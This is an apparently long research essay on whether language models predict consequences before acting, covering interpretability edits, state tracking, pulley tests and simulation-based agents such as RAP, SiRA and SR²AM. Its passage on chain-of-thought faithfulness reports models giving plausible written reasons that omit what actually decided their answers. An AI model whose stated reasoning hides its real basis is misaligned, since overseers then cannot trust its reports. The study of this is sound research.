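A planned rhyme such as "rabbit" is a target. Once its representation is active, the network has to find words that lead to it. It doesn't need a forward model to predict the outcomes of different choices.

The edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku show that a plan of sorts influences the text, but not that the model evaluates the plan by predicting its consequences, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. Two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, but the model could have selected "rabbit" because the word is associated with carrots, without predicting how either line would turn out.

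A model could also plan its answer to a practical question without predicting what any action would lead to. It might select "move the glass" in advance and write sensible reasons that lead up to it. That would be planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition even if the model had only recalled the advice.

Another experiment by the Anthropic researchers is somewhat closer to simulation, because it involves a chain of steps inside a single forward pass. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The researchers found features representing Texas that linked "Dallas" in the prompt to "Austin" in the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the network used an intermediate result that it never wrote out, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the answer.

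This experiment has the form of a good test for a rollout, in which an experimenter changes a middle step and the end changes to match. But the middle step here, Texas, is the location of Dallas and not an event that follows it. The network chained two fixed facts and didn't predict how anything would change.

### Following events through a limited number of layers

Keeping track of changes requires something like a forward model. Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups and a text describes a series of swaps. To determine where the ball ends up, a model could compute the arrangement after the first swap, apply the second swap to that, and so on.

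The network's depth limits how many steps of this kind it can take before it writes anything, because each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. If every layer applied one swap, a network with 62 layers, like Gemma-3-27B, could follow at most 62 swaps in a forward pass.

The network can find the ball faster by combining swaps. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, which the network can work out without knowing where the ball is. One layer can combine all the swaps in pairs at once, the next can combine those results in pairs, and so on. After *k* layers, each combination covers 2ᵏ swaps, so eight swaps need three layers and 1,000 need ten. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained on problems of this kind learned methods close to this one. Some first used a shortcut, checking whether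 the total rearrangement was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements.

A network that combines swaps in this way has learned how actions change the state, but it doesn't produce a rollout in the strict sense. It can find the arrangement after the eighth swap by combining the first four swaps with the last four, without working out the arrangement after the seventh. Othello-GPT's ability to find the board in a single layer also suggests that a network can track the state without a strict rollout.

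The method works well for cups because two rearrangements always combine into another simple rearrangement. Most events don't combine this simply. If a scene has ten yes-or-no facts, it can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states, and an event may affect each of them differently. To combine two such events before knowing the state, a network might have to compute the result for all 1,024. Starting from the actual state and applying one event at a time would take much less computation, but each event would use up layers.

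Theory also sets a limit for very long sequences. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can solve. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects over a sequence of any length is probably not one of them, though this depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture. The result concerns sequences that grow without limit, so it has little bearing on everyday questions, which may involve four or five events.

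Depth therefore doesn't rule out a short simulation inside one forward pass. The network could also follow several options in parallel, so comparing three actions over five events each would take no more sequential layers than following one, apart from the final comparison. But not all the layers are available for simulation, because the early ones have to work out what the text describes. In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme didn't reach the line break until about layer 30.

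### Pulleys that lift nothing

Pulley systems are a more direct test of whether models work through a mechanism. Psychologists have long used them to study mental simulation, because people tend to imagine the rope moving from one pulley to the next. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on pulley systems. The models received the drawings as computer code that lists where each rope and pulley goes.

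In the first study, the models had to estimate *mechanical advantage*, the factor by which a pulley system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls the rope half as hard but twice as far. The true values ran from 1 to 5, so the researchers set chance at 20%. The best model, GPT-4o, gave the right value 26.1% of the time, and the others did so about 23% of the time.

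The number of pulleys predicted the models' estimates better than any other feature of the drawings. Counting pulleys is a reasonable shortcut, since real systems with more pulleys tend to have a higher mechanical advantage, but the researchers had added pulleys that only redirect the rope. Once they accounted for features like the number of pulleys, a higher true advantage did not predict higher estimates for three of the four models. GPT-4o's estimates also tracked the true value to some extent.

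The other two studies asked the models to pick the better of two systems with equal numbers of pulleys, so that counting couldn't help.

| The system that doesn't work | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Parts placed at random | 80.7% |
| Parts connected, but pulling the rope doesn't move the weight | 50.8% |

The models could usually tell a working system from a jumbled one. When both systems looked orderly and only one could lift the weight, their accuracy was close to chance. GPT-4o scored slightly above chance, at 55.3%, but it didn't consistently get the same pairs right when the order of the two systems was switched, as it should have if it had understood those pairs.

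Following the pull of the rope from one part to the next would show that the pull never reached the weight, so Robertson and Wolff's result is good evidence that these models weren't simulating these systems reliably. It doesn't show why, because a model also has to work out from lists of coordinates which rope touches which pulley, and one that got this wrong would fail even if it could simulate well. The result also can't show what later models do, since GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024.

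The prompts invited the models to reason step by step in writing, so they were not limited to a single forward pass. If anything, this makes the failure more striking, because they could have traced the rope in words. In the study with jumbled parts, the models' explanations were often wrong even when their answers were right. For example, GPT-4's explanation for choosing one system was that it had "more pulleys", although both had three.

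Success on pulley problems wouldn't prove simulation either, because a model can often find the mechanical advantage by counting the stretches of rope that hold up the load. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that very large models did particularly well on pulley tasks, but that models had trouble with gears and liquids, which also call for mental simulation in people. A general ability to simulate mechanisms should help with all three. The paper considers two explanations: models can reason about only some kinds of mechanism, or they have found shortcuts for pulleys.

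### The missing experiment

Researchers have shown that a language model answering questions about a described situation can represent parts of the scene, work out the effects of events reported in the text, and use an unwritten intermediate result to reach an answer. They have also shown that some models choose a later word in advance. None of these studies shows a model predicting the outcomes of two possible actions and comparing them to choose one.

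An experiment that could show whether language models look ahead before they write would need a problem with two options and a few steps. Suppose a text describes three water tanks joined by pipes and asks which of two valves to open to keep a cellar dry. Opening the first would fill tank A, which would overflow into tank B and then into the cellar. Opening the second would fill tank C, which has a drain. The pipes should differ from problem to problem so the model can't rely on familiar wording, and the model should answer with a single word so it can't reason in writing.

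The researchers would look for activity that represents tank B overflowing if someone opens the first valve, even though no valve is open yet. They would then edit only that prediction so that tank B stays half empty. If the model is simulating, the edit should change what it predicts for the cellar when the first valve is opened, but not when the second is. To test whether the edit also changes the model's answer, the researchers could change the text so that the drain is blocked and tank C also overflows into the cellar. Both valves would then be equally bad, so the same edit should make the model choose the first.

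The model's prediction for the cellar has to change along with its answer, and the prediction has to change in later layers than the one the researchers edited. If only the answer switched, the edit might just have made the first valve sound safer. In the version with the blocked drain, the researchers would also need to edit the prediction for the second valve so that it has tank C not overflowing, and the model would then have to choose that valve.

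The methods for this already exist. Replacing Texas with California was an edit of the same kind, and Ma and Rui's patching needs no extra training. Choosing a suitable model is harder, because Hanna and Ameisen could trace features only in Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, and those models planned very little beyond the next few words. Failing to find simulation in them would be only weak evidence about much larger models.

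## Whether language models simulate when they reason in writing

A model that reasons in writing can spread a simulation over many forward passes. It can write down a predicted state, read it back and predict what follows, for as many steps as it has room for. Asked about the glass and the cat, it might write what will happen if you leave the glass and what will happen if you move it, and then advise you to move it. This is sandbox simulation only if the two predictions affected the advice, though it looks the same either way.

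### Every text as a rollout

Some writers call all of a language model's output simulation. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), a researcher who writes as janus argued that GPT-3 and similar models are simulators, and that the characters in their text are things they simulate. Such a model samples each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far:

$$x_{t+1}\sim P(\,\cdot\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t)$$

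If the state is the text so far, reasoning in writing is a rollout, because the model repeatedly applies the same function to its own output.

If the model continues the story of the cat and writes that the glass breaks, it has described one future for one course of action. To choose between actions, it would have to continue the story from "You leave the glass" and again from "You move the glass", preferably several times each because the sampling is random, and then judge the endings. Ordinary continuation doesn't include these steps, and the model, like the weather emulator, has no planner.

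The model also predicts text rather than events. Writers seldom mention a glass at the edge of a table unless it is about to fall, so such glasses probably break more often in stories than in real life.

A further objection is that a model can produce such text without simulating a world internally. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds illustrate this in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object before answering questions about it, but a language model can give consistent answers without having picked one. If the user regenerates the model's final reveal, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. Similarly, a story can read as if the model had followed the cat through the air when it had only found words that fit. We can't tell from the text whether the model did follow the cat, because that depends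 on its internal activity.

### Whether the written outcomes determine the choice

Writing out a chain of thought often improves a model's decisions. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models on a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions. But a written prediction can accompany a good decision without causing it. The model might have chosen "move the glass" before writing the prediction, much as some models choose a rhyme in advance.

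One way to find out is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the model's reasoning short at different points and made it answer immediately. The model's answers with and without the reasoning differed more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue from there, and the effect again varied widely between tasks. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning.

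A model probably depends on its writing when a problem is too hard for it to solve in one pass. If so, the consequences it writes about a cat and a glass may have little effect on its answer, while it may need to write out the chain from newspaper to cable to lamp. Lanham and colleagues didn't test this, because their questions weren't about choosing between actions and they didn't edit predicted outcomes separately. One test would be to change "the cat will knock it over" to "the cat will step round it" and leave the rest alone. If the model then advises leaving the glass, it may have used the predicted outcome or only responded to the reassuring tone. To tell these apart, a second edit could keep the original prediction about the cat and make moving the glass end badly.

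Written reasoning can also leave out what determined an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. A model's written comparison of outcomes could hide a similar bias.

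### RAP: searching a tree of written states

Some programs compare outcomes themselves instead of leaving that to the model. They call the model separately to propose actions and to predict their results, then score the predicted results, so the predictions are at least available when the program chooses.

An early example is RAP (short for "reasoning via planning"), which Hao, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). One of its tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks. RAP solves it as follows:

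1. It describes the present state in words, such as "the blue block is on the red block, and the red block is on the table".
2. The language model rates the possible moves.
3. The same model reads the state and one of the moves, and writes the state that would follow.
4. The program scores the step by how likely the model found the move and how many of the goal's conditions the new state meets.
5. Monte Carlo tree search uses these scores to decide which line of moves to extend next. After a set number of rounds, the program returns the best plan it has found.

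With LLaMA-33B, a fairly small model, RAP solved 64% of the puzzles on average, about a third more than the much stronger GPT-4 solved with an ordinary chain of thought.

The search takes far more computation than a chain of thought, though, which writes out a single plan. Twenty rounds of search on a six-move puzzle can require up to 120 predicted states. Blocksworld also suits the method unusually well because its rules are simple and the program can count how many goal conditions a state meets. Part of the scorer therefore comes from the programmers, not the language model.

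### SiRA: predicting the next web page

Web pages have no such simple rules. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SimuRA*, applied the idea to an agent that uses a web browser. They have since renamed the system SiRA, for "simulative reasoning architecture". Two of them, Mingkai Deng and Eric Xing, also wrote the paper that describes a world model as a sandbox for thought experiments, and SiRA puts that view into practice. Before each action it goes through five steps:

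1. An *encoder* summarises the page in words and adds the summary to a memory of earlier pages and actions.
2. A *policy* suggests 20 actions, such as "refine search to direct flights", and the program merges the ones that amount to the same thing.
3. A *world model* predicts a summary of the page that would follow each distinct action.
4. A *critic* judges each predicted page 20 times for progress towards the goal, and the program turns these verdicts into a score.
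5. An *actor* turns the best-scoring action into a browser command.

All five parts of SiRA are the same language model, GPT-4o, with different prompts. It looks only one action ahead. For comparison, Deng and colleagues ran the same system without simulation, so it committed to the first action its policy suggested.

| Test | Number of tasks | First suggestion | With simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
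| Flight searches with several constraints | 90 | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| Questions that need several websites | 100 | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| General tasks on simulated websites | 100 | 19.0% | 23.0% |

Correct answers on flight searches rose from 13 to 29, a solid gain. On the general tasks the gain is only four out of 100, which could easily be chance. The scores in the table for questions that need several websites include partial credit, and the share of fully correct answers rose only from 3% to 4%.

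The project page for *SiRA*, by Deng, Hou and colleagues, leads with a more striking figure, an increase from 0% to 32.2% on flight searches. That figure compares SiRA with a different browsing agent, which ended 93.3% of its runs in action errors, so it is weak evidence about simulation.

Simulation seems to have helped partly by making the agent less likely to get stuck repeating an action. Such repetition ended 44.4% of the flight searches without simulation and 18.9% with it. This makes sense, since an action predicted to leave the page unchanged shouldn't score well. However, Deng and colleagues noticed that the simulating planner got worse with newer versions of GPT-4o, perhaps because those versions responded differently to the same prompts.

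SiRA uses far more computation than the plain planner. If the 20 suggestions include only five distinct actions, SiRA needs 20 calls to suggest them, 5 to predict the pages and 100 to score them, for a total of 125 calls where the plain planner makes one. An episode can last 30 actions, which would take 3,750 calls. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent is slower than most and hope to speed it up by caching results and running calls in parallel. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes a similar agent that uses software tools, simulating the output of each tool call and revising its plan before it runs any of them.

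### Agents that may simulate but don't have to

RAP and SiRA build simulation into their procedure. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, made it optional. They tested nine models that read text and images on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. At each turn, the model could act or first try an action in a world model and see the result. The world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

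| Model | Tasks in which it simulated | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average when they could simulate, one did the same, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did slightly better. GPT-5 improved by more than its average on two tasks where one bad move can ruin an attempt. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Performance fell further when the researchers forced the models to simulate before acting.

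They also gave the models questions about pictures and let them use a video generator as the world model. GPT-5 never used it and GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of questions, but the two Llama models used it for over a third. Access to the generator made almost no difference to accuracy.

Qian and colleagues attributed about 15% of cases to misuse of the predicted outcomes. Some models repeatedly simulated and replanned without making progress. Others tended to simulate one action they already favoured and treat the result as confirmation, instead of comparing several actions. Models that simulated more often in a task succeeded less often, but this is weak evidence of harm, because a difficult task gives a model more reason to simulate.

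The set-up may explain part of the decline. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated step counts towards the same limit as a real one, so an agent that simulates has fewer turns left in which to act. It is reasonable to count simulated steps this way, but an agent could benefit from every prediction and still run out of turns.

Even so, a perfect forward model was not enough. These agents had to decide for themselves which actions to try, how to read the results and when to stop, whereas SiRA's program makes those decisions for its model. They were 2024 and 2025 models with no special training in using a simulator, and Qian and colleagues suggest training as the remedy.

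### Learning when to simulate

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a model to decide when to plan. In their system, SR²AM, each turn begins with a stage called the *configurator*, in which the model chooses whether to make a new plan, keep the old one or act directly. A plan lists the present state, an action, the state the model expects to follow, the next action, and so on. The model writes all this in its chain of thought, whereas SiRA uses separate calls.

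To make training examples for the main version, Deng and colleagues collected the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, as it solved problems with a search engine, a browser and a Python interpreter. Another language model marked the turns that needed planning and wrote out each plan in the new format. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,787 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers.

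Over 11 sets of problems in mathematics, science, data tables and web research, SR²AM averaged 71.3%. MiroThinker, a model of the same size that reasons without this structure, averaged 74.2% but used about twice as many reasoning tokens (11,295 per problem, compared with 5,518).

Reinforcement learning made the model plan further ahead, but only slightly more often. Plans of two or more steps rose from 5.3% to 14.9% of turns, while turns without a plan fell from 15.6% to 13.6%. After training, the model still planned only one step ahead in roughly 70% of turns.

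A plan of this kind also predicts the consequences of only one line of action. Its format has no place for alternatives, so the model can compare actions only in the free-form reasoning around the plan. Deng and colleagues did not check whether the predicted states came true, but they list this as a possible further analysis. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also propose training agents to plan with a world model, arguing that language-model agents still only react in long tasks.

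### Predicting what other people will do

Many everyday choices depend on what someone else believes. In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) give the example of a woman whose mug ends up in a cabinet while she is looking away. A model that tracks only objects will predict that she goes to the cabinet, while one that also tracks her beliefs will predict that she looks where she left the mug.

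They tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 448 situations described in text, pictures or video. For each situation, the model had to pick which of six actions a named person would most likely take next. In the fullest version of the test, a program made the model describe the physical scene and everyone's state of mind, then work out what the named person could perceive and know. The model then predicted the physical and mental states that would follow each action. A scorer rated each predicted future for whether the person would choose that action and whether it was physically possible and socially appropriate, and the program picked the action with the highest score.

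| What the model does | Average score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| Answers directly | 63.3 |
| Reasons in writing first | 74.6 |
| Reasons six times and takes a majority vote | 77.9 |
| Writes free-form notes on the situation first | 80.3 |
| Fills in a structured description of physical and mental states | 82.6 |
| Also simulates and scores each action | 87.9 |

People scored 98.5. The full procedure was the best for all eight models, but on average the steps before the model simulated any action produced 19.3 points of its 24.6-point lead over direct answering. Much of that gain came from describing the scene carefully. This is the second of the three routes to the advice about the glass, in which a model reads its answer off the scene.

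For GPT-5.6 Sol, the full procedure improved most on direct answers in scenes about relations between people, by 26.4 points, compared with 14.0 in scenes about objects. This fits the idea that direct answers tend to miss hidden beliefs. It doesn't show that the model has to simulate a mind, since the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" answers the question about the mug. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites results suggesting that models may be able to solve current theory-of-mind tests without explicitly simulating mental states.

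*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes a gap between inferring what someone believes and using that belief to predict what they will do. A model might correctly state that a woman thinks her mug is still on the table, yet predict that she will open the cabinet where it is now. Simulating each possible action could also reduce such errors by making the model consider her belief each time.

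### Prediction, computation or a better scorer

All these systems use more computation than answering directly does, so their gains might come from the extra computation rather than from what the model predicts. Lanham and colleagues tested a simple form of this explanation by replacing the written reasoning with a string of dots of the same length. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the content of the reasoning mattered and not only its length.

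Deng and colleagues tried to rule out computation as the explanation for SiRA's results by using o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, as planners without simulation. These models got only 1.1% and 3.3% of the flight searches right, far below the 14.4% that GPT-4o got with its first suggestion, and they made many more action errors. They probably worked badly with the system's prompts, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of computation.

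The benchmark of human decisions provides better evidence. Writing free-form notes before answering scored 80.3, compared with 77.9 for a majority vote over six chains of reasoning, so describing the situation helped more than repeated reasoning did. Fei and Zhao conclude that simulation also helped more than repeated reasoning, because the full procedure beat the vote by 10 points. This is less convincing because the full procedure needs about 21 model calls, if each description, prediction and scoring takes one, while the vote needs only six.

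The critic's effect is harder to separate from that of the predictions. SiRA's plain planner takes the first suggestion, while the full system draws 20 suggestions, predicts their results and has a critic score them. A critic that saw only the 20 suggestions, with no predictions, might also have rejected a click that the agent had already tried three times. Deng and colleagues report no version with the critic but without the predictions. Another useful control would swap the predicted pages of two actions before the critic sees them, which would keep the number of calls the same. If the choice followed the pages, the predictions would be determining it.

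Fei and Zhao likewise added simulation and the scorer in the same step, but two of their other experiments help. In one, they kept the scorer and all six simulated futures, but made the model predict the physical and mental changes independently of each other. The average fell from 87.9 to 81.5, slightly below the 82.6 that the models reached with no simulation at all. A scorer and extra calls are therefore not enough if the predictions are poor. (Poor predictions may also have misled a scorer that would have done better with none.)

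In the other experiment, they replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's predicted futures with ones that human annotators had approved. Its score rose from 90.7 to 94.2, a bigger gain than correcting any other single stage produced. This is close to editing the predicted outcomes, and it shows that the predictions affect the choice. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because annotators who know which action is right might describe its outcome more favourably.

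In SR²AM, explicit predictions made much less difference. Deng and colleagues trained a model on plans that included a sequence of actions and expected states, and it scored 66.6% before reinforcement learning. When they trained it on plans in unstructured text, without that sequence, it scored 65.2%. Each figure comes from 990 runs and has a standard error of at least 1.5 points, so the difference could be chance. A model trained on the teacher's original reasoning, with no added plans, scored 65.3% and used about a fifth fewer tokens.

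Removing the free-form reasoning and keeping only the structured plans hurt performance far more, lowering the score to 46.8%. It also cut the reasoning to about a quarter of its length, so the drop could again come from losing content, losing computation, or both. The free-form reasoning may also have contained predictions. A sentence such as "that page will probably be out of date, so I'll search for a newer one" contains a prediction and a choice based on it, even though it isn't labeled as a plan.
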